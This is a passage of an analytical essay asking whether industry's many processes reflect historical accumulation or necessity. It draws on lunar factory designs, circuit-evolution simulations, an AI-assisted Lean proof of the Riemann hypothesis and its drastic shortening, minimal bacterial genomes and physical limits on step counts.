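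Ellery has also proposed replacing chips with vacuum tubes, which need only a few materials, mainly metals and glass, and no chip factory. But tubes sacrifice an extreme amount of performance for this simplicity. ENIAC, a 30-ton computer from 1945, had about 18,000 tubes, while SMIC's newest process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. Matching the number of switches in that square millimeter would take about 6,300 ENIACs, weighing about 190,000 tons. Tubes can be much smaller than ENIAC's, and they might control a mining robot, but they couldn't run the AI that plans its work.

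The list of imported "vitamin" parts has hardly changed since the 1970s. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* summarizes a study in which processors, precision sensors, high-tolerance bearings, and the core and controls of a nuclear reactor still come from Earth.

### Machine tools, wire, sheet and motors

A factory on Earth would have air, water and much better ores. In an online debate in 2026, a manufacturing engineer argued that AI could automate a stripped-down industrial core, which would then grow without human labor. The core would make machine tools, wire, sheet metal and electric motors, among other things, and would buy chips and rare earths from outside until it could make them too.

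The engineer was answering the common bottleneck argument that output can rise at most tenfold if AI automates 90% of the economy and the other 10% can't grow. This limit holds only if all industries have to grow together. An industrial core that needs little from the other 10% could grow much further, as factories grew faster than farms during the Industrial Revolution.

A critic replied that such a core would be very hard to separate from the rest of industry. Almost every industry needs steel, concrete and copper wire, or depends on something that does, usually within about three links of the supply chain. To be independent, a core in the Australian outback would have to make nearly all of these staples at close to world prices. The critic thought this would take an economy at least as big as a large country's. The engineer agreed that the core would be very big, but expected it to be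 far smaller than today's manufacturing, which mostly serves consumers.

The critic's point about staples partly supports the engineer, because a thousand products that need steel can share one way of making it. Rare inputs, such as a special lubricant for one machine or a sensor for another, are a bigger problem because each can require a supply chain that nothing else uses. The requirement to match world prices also applies only while there is a world market, so AI systems left on their own could accept a small, expensive steel mill.

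The engineer also described ways to make products easier for robots to assemble. Stamped metal bars can replace floppy wires, and foam can form inside a refrigerator wall instead of arriving in sheets. These examples change the product's form and might remove a few operations. The engineer's more striking claim was that equipment built in-house is sometimes simpler and more reliable than comparable equipment from suppliers, at a tiny fraction of the cost. This would be good evidence of a lot of surplus complexity in industry if it were common, but it is one person's experience, and high prices may reflect suppliers' profits or features that other customers want. Neither side in the debate listed the processes that a core would need.

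### Where the savings came from

NASA's team eliminated 66 of the 84 elements and nearly all the techniques for making parts. Little of this is evidence about the effect of history. A company building a nitric acid plant on an empty site in Texas would still choose a platinum catalyst, because platinum is available and the electric spark method wastes power. The spark method is simpler, but nobody would choose it on cost, so the reduction in complexity counts toward the aim ratio.

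Some of the simplification was also a response to conditions on the Moon. Ore on Earth at 0.5% copper has roughly 350 times as much copper as lunar soil, so a factory on Earth whose machines were 1% copper would need only about 2 kilograms of ore per kilogram of machinery. Its designers would have little reason to give up copper, except perhaps to avoid depending on a distant mine, which is one of the problems Lee raised. The lunar factory needs an elaborate acid plant partly because it has no rich ores, so a version on Earth might use more elements but fewer operations.

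The comparison with 300 techniques is also unfair because those techniques serve an economy that makes everything from contact lenses to ships, while the seed only has to make more of itself. NASA's designers accepted worse performance, whereas the aim ratio is supposed to hold performance fixed. Dividing 84 elements by 18 gives a ratio of 4.7, but this is based on a count of materials from a design on paper and should not be read as a ratio of steps.

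Supporters of the form-only view can point out that all the complete designs keep the same stages: digging, refining, shaping, assembly, power and control. But these stages are so broad that any industry would have them. Within each stage, the designs suggest that engineers who care about simplicity can get by with much less variety than industry uses now, which is roughly what Byrnes claims about chipmaking. The evidence for this is strongest for structural parts and almost absent for electronics, where the designers mostly import the finished product or assume a small plant that nobody has designed in full.

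Blank-sheet designs support the accumulation view less than one might expect. None of them lists steps in existing factories that a fresh design could drop at the same cost and performance. If such steps were common, engineers who badly needed to save mass would have had good reason to look for them. But they worked from handbooks of standard methods and may not have known which steps were historical leftovers.

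### Machines that build with molecules

All of this assumes that industry goes on melting, casting and etching. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, imagines a later stage in which it doesn't. They describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the workers, and factories full of robots build more robots and factories. The number of robots might double in about a year at first.
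3. Nanotechnology takes over, with tiny machines that can build a very wide range of structures. Doubling times might fall to days or weeks.

The estimate for the second stage comes partly from American manufacturing, which each year produces about half the value of its own buildings and equipment. That implies a doubling time of two years, and Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation and better management to shorten it. They expect a whole network of factories, rather than any single robot, to copy itself, so the second stage also faces the problem of closure.

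The third stage, atomically precise manufacturing, might avoid it. A machine would put molecules or atoms in chosen positions, so making a different product would mostly mean running a different program. Such a machine could replace hundreds of techniques for shaping and joining materials. Because the saving would come from new knowledge, it would be almost no evidence of whether today's factories contain historical leftovers. Cotra's suggestion that superintelligent systems might use small, partly biological devices is similar.

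Davidson and Hadshar base their fastest doubling times on living things. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A critic objected online that animals eat food in which other organisms have already done most of the chemistry, which is like a factory finding finished components on the ground. Plants are a better comparison, and duckweed can double its mass in two or three days using light, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved salts. But duckweed doesn't have to refine metal from solid rock, which takes much more energy.

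Cells are also the only complete self-replicators that anyone has simplified and tested. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute cut a bacterium's genome from about 900 genes to 473. The resulting cell still reproduced, but took about three hours instead of one and could live only in a rich broth that supplied many of the molecules it needed. Like the lunar designers, the researchers got a simpler system by accepting slower growth and relying on outside supplies.

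## Circuits, algorithms and proofs with measurable length

Nobody knows the smallest number of genes a cell can live on, or the smallest number of processes in a self-sufficient industry. Logic circuits, algorithms and formal proofs are easier to study, because anyone can count their parts exactly and mathematicians have sometimes proved that no shorter version exists. They are also easy to redesign, so researchers can use them to see what happens to surplus parts when old equipment doesn't limit changes.

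### Circuits that evolve from a single gate

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, used a computer to invent logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into outputs of 0 and 1. Most of their runs start with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone.

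The program has a list of useful functions, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. It repeats these operations:

1. Pick between two and twelve existing components at random and wire them together at random.
2. Work out the new circuit's output for every possible input.
3. Keep the circuit if it comes closer to a listed function than any existing circuit does, or if it does the same job as an existing circuit at a lower cost.
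4. Put it in place of the old circuit everywhere, including inside larger circuits, and make it available as a component.

Within 250,000 steps, the program built circuits as complex as a 4-bit adder, which adds two numbers of four binary digits each. With a shorter list of functions that lead up to addition, it found an 8-bit adder in fewer than 64,000 steps. An 8-bit adder is one of more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs, so blind search would practically never find it. The program reached it by building simpler circuits first. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder (which adds two bits and a carry) from the shorter list, a million steps didn't produce even a 2-bit adder.

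The order of invention differed between runs and temporarily affected which components circuits used. In one run, the program discovered implication, which gives 0 only if its first input is 1 and its second is 0, before it discovered negation, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Negation is the simpler function, but implication was used in far more circuits because the program found it first. Its use later declined as negation and other simpler components replaced it.

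Some circuits also contained the kinds of surplus that the accumulation view predicts. One 2-bit adder combined a component that got the lowest digit wrong with a workaround, extra circuitry that corrected the error. A 4-bit adder included a 3-bit adder that wasn't connected to anything. But Arthur and Polak report that such redundancies usually disappeared during the run, because smaller circuits replaced the ones that had them.

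In another version of the experiment, which started with implication instead of NAND, "similarly complicated circuits evolved." "Complicated" here refers to the jobs the circuits could do, not the number of gates they needed, so the result supports the form-only view less than it seems to.

### The smallest possible adders

Arthur and Polak don't report how many gates their circuits contain. They were studying how complex things evolve, and they regarded the design of efficient circuits as a solved problem. Textbooks provide the figures for comparison. A full adder takes nine NAND gates with two inputs each, and the lowest pair of digits takes only five because there is no carry to add. An adder for two *n*-bit numbers therefore takes

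9 × (*n* − 1) + 5 gates

That is 32 gates for four bits and 68 for eight. If the designer may use any two-input gate, the total falls to 5*n* − 3, or 17 and 37. The Russian mathematician N. P. Red'kin proved in 1981 that no circuit of such gates can do it with fewer.

The 4-bit adder with the unconnected part shows how large the surplus could get. Its working parts are a full adder and a 3-bit adder, and the unconnected part is a second 3-bit adder. If every part were as small as in the textbook, the working parts would have 32 gates and the unconnected one 23, so the whole circuit would be 1.7 times as large as necessary. The actual ratio may have been higher, since the parts weren't necessarily minimal.

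Selection for low cost wouldn't always reduce the number of gates either, because of how the program calculates cost. A single gate costs 1, but a finished component costs only as much as the number of parts directly inside it, however many gates those parts contain. Arthur and Polak's reason is that a packaged component becomes a commodity. Consider two ways of making a full adder:

| Design | Cost in the simulation | NAND gates |
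|---|---|---|
| Nine NAND gates wired directly | 9 | 9 |
| Two 1-bit adders and an OR circuit | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 6 + 6 + 3 = 15 |

The program would keep the second design, which has two-thirds more gates. Similarly, a company that buys a cheap standard pump can tell little from the price about how many steps it took to make. The extra gates come from pursuing low cost, so they belong to the aim ratio and would remain after the program had removed every historical leftover.

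### Replacement at no cost

Leftovers disappear from the simulation because, by assumption, a better component immediately replaces the old one everywhere at no cost. The old component's own parts then disappear too if nothing else uses them, so a single improvement can set off an avalanche of removals.

Real industry can't do this, which is why old PVC plants still use mercury and chipmakers still use 6-inch masks. A replacement in the simulation also gives exactly the same output for every input as the part it replaces, whereas a new catalyst in a real plant may need purer gas or wear out faster.

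Suppose that 50 circuits use a component and somebody finds a version with two fewer gates. If replacement takes no effort, switching all 50 circuits eliminates 100 gates. If each replacement takes as much effort as adding three gates, no user gains by switching, and the 100 surplus gates stay. Later circuits would use the new component, but the older ones would permanently keep the version invented first. Changing the effort of replacement is therefore enough to make the effects of history accumulate in a simulation instead of disappearing. Growth would still dilute the surplus. If 350 new circuits joined the original 50, only an eighth of all the circuits would contain the old component.

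Arthur and Polak's results therefore can't show whether industry has accumulated layers, but they suggest that useless layers persist mainly because replacing them is expensive.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

A much larger example of easy replacement came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it for months with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was a program in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that there was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

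Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, another Anthropic researcher, posted two much shorter versions, written with colleagues and Claude. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the shorter one and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves the same five theorems as the original and passed every check.

| Version | All lines | Lines of code only |
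|---|---|---|
| Original (November 20) | 17.5 million | About 15 million |
| Original after trimming by volunteers | 13.7 million | Not published |
| Readable rewrite (November 25) | 478,000 | About 300,000 |
| Compact rewrite (November 25) | 113,000 | About 76,000 |

The usual comparison of 17 million lines with 76,000 is inconsistent, because the larger number includes comments and blank lines and the smaller one doesn't. If both versions are counted the same way, the original is 155 times as long with comments and blank lines and nearly 200 times as long without them.

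What the count includes matters even more, as it did for PVC. Both versions start from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original proof was seven times the size of Mathlib, which implies that the library has about 2.5 million lines. If all of Mathlib is included, the original has 20 million lines and the shortened version has 2.6 million, so the ratio falls from 155 to less than 8. The proof uses only some of the library, so counting from the axioms of mathematics would give a ratio somewhere in between.

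Very little of the surplus code was unused. Jay reports that automatic tools could remove at most about 8% of the code as unused, and the reduced version never compiled. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the original's 175,187 files, shows that every file except the main one is imported by at least one other file. Yet more than 99% of the text was unnecessary. Looking for idle steps in a factory could therefore miss most of its surplus, because a step can be in constant use but exist only because of how somebody arranged the other steps.

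Volunteers who trimmed the proof piece by piece cut it by about a fifth. Sernau replaced definitions with their full contents, producing a long, flat argument that exposed simplifications across file boundaries, then condensed the result back into definitions. Some sections needed entirely new arguments. Most of the surplus was there because the aim had been to find a proof, and nobody had yet tried to find a short one. No one had chosen that surplus deliberately or was locked in to it.

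By the definitions used for the valve example, the surplus counted toward the knowledge ratio until November 25, because nobody knew a shorter version. From that day it counted toward the history ratio, as happened with ibuprofen, but the volunteers switched to the readable rewrite almost at once, which eliminated most of the surplus.

Progress nearly stopped after the rewrite. Over the next two days, volunteers made more than 2,000 further edits, but the proof stayed at about 480,000 lines, according to Dehaye (2026) in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*. The number of definitions and theorems that the main result depends on fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye, a mathematician who was working on a shorter proof, thinks the effort is stuck in a local minimum, where no small change helps and only a bigger one would.

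The compact version had less than a quarter as many lines as the readable one and was available the whole time, which makes it easy to believe that code with nothing left to cut can be far from the shortest design. The same may be true of an industry. However, the longer version deliberately includes explanations and a clearer structure for human readers, which probably account for most of its extra length.

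Even the compact version is unlikely to be the shortest possible. Jay quotes a commenter who had used an OpenAI model to finish about 70% of a separate proof in 35,000 lines. At the same rate, the whole proof would take 50,000 lines, though the remaining 30% may well be the hardest part.

### Faster algorithms with longer designs

In the fall of 2026, AI also improved some algorithms that computer scientists had been trying to speed up for decades, though the gains were usually tiny. One of these algorithms solves 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² operations for a list of *n* numbers. Another solves all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook method for this takes about *n*³ operations for *n* points.

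Most experts believed that no method could lower either exponent. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a draft from two years earlier that explains why. Many people had tried and failed, which the author concedes is not mathematical evidence, and the author simply thought the belief was true. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) then presented an algorithm discovered by Claude that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

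In October, OpenAI also published a method for multiplying large numbers that takes very slightly fewer than the *n* log *n* operations of the previous best method. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, puts the reduction in the logarithm's exponent at about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. In November, OpenAI settled how many operations are needed to compute a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The number is about *n* times the square root of log *n* in the standard linear-circuit model, where each operation adds multiples of two earlier numbers. Andreas Maier described that result in December.

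The table ignores constant factors and gives the ratio of old to new operations when *n* is one million:

| Problem | Old method | New method | Old operations / new operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | *n*² | *n*^1.9992 | 1.011 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | *n*³ | *n*^2.9995 | 1.007 |
| Multiplying *n*-bit numbers | *n* log *n* | *n* (log *n*)^(1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵) | 1 + 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |
| Fourier transform | *n* log *n* | *n* √(log *n*) | 4.5 |

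For 3SUM, the new method would halve the work only once the list reached about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For shortest paths, the new method isn't the fastest at realistic sizes. An earlier algorithm by Ryan Williams saves a factor that grows roughly like 2^√(log *n*), which is about 22 for a million points, and the new method overtakes it only when *n* has more than a million digits. Constant factors would change these numbers, but they are unlikely to help the new methods, which are much more complicated.

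The complexity of an algorithm's design is different from the number of operations it performs. The textbook method for shortest paths uses three nested loops to check, for every possible stopover and every pair of points, whether going through the stopover is shorter. This takes about five lines of code, but with 1,000 points a computer runs the check a billion times.

The new algorithm performs fewer operations for large enough *n*, but its design is far longer. It first turns the problem into counting triangles in a network, and then into multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers. Only some entries of the product matter, so the algorithm takes a method for multiplying such tables that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. For tables ten numbers wide, the main theorem applies only if they are at least 10¹⁸ numbers long, and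 the method then takes about 14% fewer operations than the full product has entries.

Circuits are a special case because each gate operates once per calculation, so the size of the design equals the number of operations. A designer can use fewer gates than operations by reusing parts. The textbook 8-bit adder has 68 gates, but one full adder of nine gates can do the same job by adding one pair of digits at a time and storing the carry between pairs. This saves most of the gates but takes eight rounds instead of one.

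Factories face the same tradeoff between a simple design and fewer steps. In chipmaking, multiple patterning repeats similar steps, like a short program with many loops. Extreme ultraviolet lithography needs fewer steps but a far more complicated design, like the new algorithm for 3SUM.

### First drafts and refined methods

The proof became about 200 times shorter in days, while decades of work on 3SUM reduced the number of operations by 1%. These figures are only partly comparable, because the first measures the length of a text, and a five-line program can't become 200 times shorter. But there is also a more general reason why first drafts shrink much more than refined methods.

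A first draft only has to work, and nobody has yet looked for repetition between its parts, so the early cuts are large and easy. Shortening a method that has been in textbooks for fifty years usually takes a discovery, because many people have already looked for a simpler or faster version and kept whatever they found. Claude's 3SUM algorithm was a first draft. Claude reinvented results that it could have taken from the literature, and people simplified the algorithm before publication.

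Refining a method doesn't guarantee that it comes close to the minimum number of operations. Engineers have tuned the fast Fourier transform since it appeared in 1965, but in the linear-circuit model it still used several times as many operations as necessary. The surplus may be smaller in practice. Jacques Morgenstern had already proved that about *n* log *n* operations are necessary if every multiplier stays below a fixed size, so the new method must use larger multipliers as *n* grows, and these could magnify rounding errors. Some earlier proofs about shortest paths had a similar restriction. They showed that *n*³ operations are necessary for programs that only add and compare distances, so they didn't rule out Alman and Vassilevska Williams's new algorithm, which uses other operations.

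Computer scientists sometimes lacked very little. The main ingredient of the 3SUM algorithm had been in print since 1982, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other formulas that didn't work. Decades of failure are some evidence that no easy improvement exists, but much weaker evidence that no moderately hard one does.

Mature industrial products such as PVC and jet engines mostly resemble refined methods. Early routes to a drug are closer to first drafts, because chemists need a few grams for testing and don't yet know whether the drug will sell. This helps explain why redesigns have shortened some drug routes much more than they have shortened PVC production.

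Industry as a whole may still partly resemble a first draft. Each company refines its own process, much as volunteers trimmed the proof one file at a time, but few people look for simplifications that cross company boundaries, and nobody has tried to minimize the number of different processes in the whole economy. But companies choose their suppliers, negotiate over specifications and pay for what they buy, so the economy has been under far more pressure to remove waste than a five-day-old proof. A 200-fold reduction in industrial steps is therefore very unlikely, but a smaller surplus of steps at the boundaries between companies is plausible.

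Simplifying industry would also take much longer than shortening the proof. Volunteers merged as many as 460 edits to the proof in an hour, because a computer can check whether a new version still proves the same theorem. A chemical company that changes a catalyst has to run the plant for months to learn how quickly the catalyst wears out, and an engine maker has to put a new part through thousands of test cycles. An AI could replace some of these trials with simulations, but only where the simulations are accurate enough.

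## Tests that could decide between the two views

Nobody has measured the history ratio for a random sample of products. Biologists and engineers have methods that could measure it, and have tried them on bacteria, proteins and rockets. These methods include removing parts from a working system, comparing systems that developed separately, calculating physical limits, and designing a replacement from scratch.

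### Removing parts until something fails

On the form-only view, removing almost any step from a factory should spoil the product or raise its cost, whereas on the accumulation view, a good share of the steps should be removable without harm.

The most thorough experiment of this kind produced a minimal bacterium with 473 genes. Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues started from a bacterium with 901 genes in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* and inserted a short piece of DNA at random places in its genome, disabling whatever gene it landed in. Cells could not live without 240 of the genes. They could live without another 229 but grew more slowly, and losing any of the other 432 made little or no difference.

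The 432 genes that seem surplus can't all be removed together, because some are redundant. If two genes do the same essential job, each looks dispensable as long as the other is present. The team designed a genome without about 90% of the 432 and built it in eight segments. Each segment worked when the rest of the genome was the original, but the eight together didn't produce a living cell. The team had to identify 26 genes to put back, and needed further rounds of redesign before it reached the final cell.

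| Version | Genes | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 901 | 60 minutes |
| After deleting harmless clusters of genes | 646 | About the same |
| First fully reduced version | 516 | 92 minutes |
| Minimal cell | 473 | 180 minutes |

The original cell has 1.4 times as many genes as the reduced version that grew equally fast, and that version has 1.4 times as many as the minimal cell. Only the first of these cuts didn't slow growth, and only in the rich laboratory broth. The team could delete 34 of the 36 genes for using carbon sources other than glucose because the broth contained plenty of glucose. Similarly, a factory could do without its refinery if it bought refined chemicals, so a deletion test has to fix the list of purchased inputs first.

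Testing parts one at a time can also make a removable part look essential. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides, encodes an assortment*, discuss genes for toxins and antitoxins, which often come in pairs. Deleting only the antitoxin lets the toxin kill the cell, but a cell without the toxin shouldn't need the antitoxin. Similarly, a factory might be unable to drop a rinse that only washes off cutting oil, but could drop both the oil and the rinse if it learned to cut dry. But the minimal cell has already lost the toxin from one such pair, and disabling the antitoxin still slows its growth, perhaps because the antitoxin does another job. The functions of about 15% of the cell's protein genes are unknown.

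Searching through combinations of deletions helps, but not always by much. In *Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models*, Rees-Garbutt, Chalkley and colleagues (2020) ran two search programs on a computer model of a related bacterium with 401 genes. One program deleted only genes that had looked dispensable individually and reduced the genome to 256 genes. The other could delete any protein gene and reached 236, but the cell with this smaller genome divided in only 18% of simulations, compared with 89% for the cell with 256 genes.

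A newly pruned system may also perform worse than it has to, because its remaining parts are still tuned for the old one. The minimal cell lost more than half of its competitive fitness but regained it after evolving for 2,000 generations. Engineers should likewise retune a shortened process before deciding that they need the removed steps.

For industry, the main obstacle is the number of combinations. A process with 50 steps has 1,225 pairs of steps, and a chip process with 1,000 steps has about half a million, so only a simulation could test them all. Even then, deletion finds only shorter versions of the existing design and could miss a much shorter one with a different layout. Volunteers missed a much shorter proof in this way when they trimmed the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 one file at a time.

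### Parts that became necessary without being useful

A deletion test can also miss surplus because a part may be indispensable today although it added nothing when it arrived. Molecular biologists have found an example in the pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells. Its rotor is a ring of proteins. Most organisms with complex cells build the ring from two kinds of protein, but fungi use three. Joseph Thornton's laboratory reconstructed the ancestor of two of the fungal proteins and found that it could fill the positions of both. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* explains how the extra kind became necessary:

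1. A gene for one of the ring's proteins duplicated, so the cell had two copies that did the same job.
2. Each copy lost a different binding surface. A single mutation in each is enough to do this.
3. Neither protein could now complete the ring without the other, so the cell needed both.

The number of proteins in the pump's ring stayed the same, but the number of kinds rose by half. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* notes that the change gave the pump no new function. At least eight other duplications appear to have followed the same pattern independently, so this wasn't a freak event.

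Proteins that pair up can get trapped in a similar way. According to UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity*, steroid hormone receptors have formed pairs for 450 million years, although the reconstructed ancient receptors work just as well alone. Water can't reach the surfaces where the partners touch, so oily amino acids can build up there harmlessly. If the partners later separated, those surfaces would be exposed and the proteins would fold badly. Thornton's group found signs of the same process in most of the hundreds of paired proteins it examined.

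Some proteins do work better in larger complexes. The ancestors of hemoglobin, for example, improved as soon as they went from pairs to groups of four. *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* concludes that for a significant fraction of proteins that group with copies of themselves, grouping probably adds nothing to their biochemical function, though evolution has conserved most of the contact surfaces to some degree.

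These experiments show that history can raise the amount of complexity, at least in cells. In industry, a plant might install a gas filter that it doesn't need. Years later, it might switch to a catalyst that tolerates less dust, and nobody would notice the lower tolerance because the gas is already clean. The plant would then need the filter, so a deletion test would count it as a necessary step. To find that the filter is surplus, engineers would have to remove it and bring back the old catalyst at the same time.

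The ratchet should be weaker in industry than in cells, because a factory pays for its filter every year and its engineers can plan two changes at once, which rarely happens in evolution. The ratchet is probably strongest where different companies own the filter and the catalyst.

### Comparing industries that developed separately

Another approach is to let history run several times. The biologist Michael Travisano and colleagues did this in 1995 with bacteria from the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), in which twelve populations descended from the same ancestor had been living on glucose. After 2,000 generations, they used one bacterium from each population to start three new populations. They then grew all 36 on maltose, a different sugar, for 1,000 generations.

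This design separates three causes of change. It measures adaptation by the change in the average of all 36 populations, chance by the variation among populations with the same founder, and history by the variation among the twelve founders' groups that chance can't explain.

The founders differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but most of that difference disappeared as their descendants adapted. Differences in cell size, which mattered less for survival, were more persistent. The analogy to industry depends on whether the number of steps is more like growth or cell size. Competition acts directly on cost and only indirectly on the number of steps, so costs could converge while step counts still differed because of history.

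Suppose three regions have never had contact, and each has two independently designed factories making the same motor from the same materials. Logarithms are convenient here because they turn ratios into differences. With base 2, a doubling always adds 1. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Factory | Main method, case 1 | Steps (log₂), case 1 | Main method, case 2 | Steps (log₂), case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
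| A1 | Casting | 49 (5.6) | Casting | 32 (5.0) |
| A2 | Casting | 56 (5.8) | Casting | 37 (5.2) |
| B1 | Forging | 45 (5.5) | Casting | 49 (5.6) |
| B2 | Forging | 52 (5.7) | Casting | 56 (5.8) |
| C1 | Printing | 52 (5.7) | Casting | 74 (6.2) |
| C2 | Printing | 60 (5.9) | Casting | 84 (6.4) |

In both cases, the two factories in each region differ by 0.2, which gives a chance variance of 0.02. Some of the variation between regional averages also comes from chance, so one has to subtract it:

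history = variance of regional averages − chance / factories per region

In case 1, the regional averages are 5.7, 5.6 and 5.8, with a variance of 0.01. The variance due to history is 0.01 − 0.02/2, or zero, so history has no effect on the length even though every region uses a different method. In case 2, the averages are 5.1, 5.7 and 6.3, with a variance of 0.36, and the variance due to history is 0.35. A typical region then differs from the average by a factor of about 1.5, although all regions use the same method. The overall average is 5.7 in both cases, or about 52 steps. If each region's first factories had averaged 104 steps, adaptation would have halved the length in both cases.

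The form-only view predicts Case 1, but Case 1 doesn't prove that view. If engineers everywhere habitually patch old designs, all six factories could have twice as many steps as they need and still have similar totals. The comparison needs a fourth region where engineers with the same knowledge have only just started building. If their factories also have about 52 steps, patching hasn't added many steps elsewhere.

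Totals can hide variation too. The LTEE website suggests that the similar fitness of its populations may not be surprising, because fitness combines the effects of many underlying changes. The total number of steps in a long production chain similarly combines many stages. If each of 100 stages takes either 5 or 10 steps at random, the total will usually be within about 7% of 750. Two regions would have almost identical totals even if they differed at many stages, though choosing the shorter version of every stage would take only 500 steps. Researchers therefore have to compare stages as well as totals.

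The result of a test can also depend on how broadly it defines form. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) found that replay experiments often give repeatable outcomes when biologists define the outcomes broadly, for instance by which gene changed rather than which mutation occurred. It also found that history matters more as lineages accumulate differences. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (Smith, Smith and colleagues) found that both distant and recent history affect how well bacteria do, but only recent history has predictable effects. Correcting for an industry's distant past may therefore be hard.

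The bigger problem is that countries copy each other, so it is hard to find industries that developed separately. The Soviet Union modeled its Magnitogorsk steelworks on an American plant in Gary, Indiana, and copied the B-29 bomber almost part for part. China's oil-based PVC plants use a process that was mature elsewhere decades earlier. If regions A and B in case 2 had copied region C, all six factories would have around 80 steps, and the history variance would fall to almost nothing. Industry would seem to have a single natural number of steps, more than twice the number region A had reached independently.

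Military secrecy has left a few better cases. For example, Soviet engineers built rocket engines that sent hot, oxygen-rich gas through their turbines, which American engineers had considered impractical. But nobody has published a comparison of the steps needed to make the two countries' engines. Researchers could also create new lineages by giving isolated teams of AI systems different old factories to improve. However, copies of one model have been trained on the same textbooks, so they would be much less independent than Travisano's bacteria.

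### What physics can and can't prove

Comparing known production routes can't show that a shorter one is impossible, but physical limits sometimes can. If the minimum number of steps that physics requires were close to the number used today, it would be nearly certain that historical accident explains only the form of industry and not its amount of complexity. A much lower minimum wouldn't refute that view, because a step that physics doesn't require may still be part of the cheapest route.

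Counting atoms gives the firmest lower limits on complexity. PVC contains chlorine, and coal and oil contain hardly any, so a factory making PVC from either one needs at least one other raw material and one reaction to combine them. This limit is correct but not very informative, because both PVC routes take eight operations even with the chlorine supplied.

Thermodynamics sets the minimum energy needed to make a product. It can also rule out a specific shortcut, since a reaction that runs uphill in energy needs power or another reaction to drive it. But one furnace can supply a little energy or a lot, so the minimum doesn't determine the number of steps.

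Purity requirements do give a number, provided that one knows how much a single stage can achieve:

stages ≥ ln(total enrichment needed) / ln(best enrichment per stage)

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and a typical reactor needs about 4%, so the ratio of light atoms to heavy ones has to rise 5.8-fold. Forcing uranium gas through a porous barrier raises the ratio by at most 0.43% per stage, so this method needs at least 412 stages. A centrifuge that raises it by 30% per stage needs only seven. The minimum of 412 therefore applies to the barrier method, not to enrichment in general. Those stages also wouldn't count as 412 steps in an industrial base, because they repeat the same operation.

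The same formula works for accuracy. Suppose a cast part is accurate to 0.1 millimeters and a bearing has to be accurate to 0.1 micrometers. If no operation can reduce the error more than tenfold, the part needs at least three more operations, such as turning, grinding and polishing. These are different operations, so the limit applies to the step count. But glassmakers had to grind and polish plate glass flat until Pilkington learned in the 1950s to float molten glass on molten tin. Gravity and surface tension then flattened the glass, so neither operation was needed.

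Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes a physical calculation that did settle something important. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out how fast a rocket can go:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass)

He concluded that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen could take a rocket into space but gunpowder couldn't. The equation also sets a minimum number of stages. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometers per second, including losses. If a tenth of each stage's mass is structure and the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometers per second, one stage can add at most 3 × ln 10, or 6.9 kilometers per second, so the rocket needs at least two. Hydrogen raises the exhaust speed to 4.4 kilometers per second and the maximum to 10.1, so a single stage could just reach orbit with hardly any cargo.

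All these limits depend on an assumption about the best possible component. Red'kin could prove the minimum size of an adder because he knew which gates a designer may use. Nobody has a complete list of the reactions or machines that an engineer may use, so physicists can usually show only that a particular method needs a certain number of steps.

### Designing for the fewest inputs

The most informative test would be to ask AI systems to design a simpler industry and then build what they propose. Epoch AI argues for similar studies. It says that people who predict Dyson spheres or nanotechnology soon after AI automates research have thought hard about how capable AI will be, but much less about how difficult those technologies are to develop. It proposes that researchers define a technology precisely, state their assumptions about the AI workers (how many there are, how fast they think and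 what robots they control), and estimate how long the work would take or what resources it would need.

Epoch could think of only one public example, a study by Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labor, and found that it could double in size within weeks. An obvious objection is that the future is too uncertain for such work. Epoch responds by citing successes like Tsiolkovsky's, but admits that it chose them because they succeeded.

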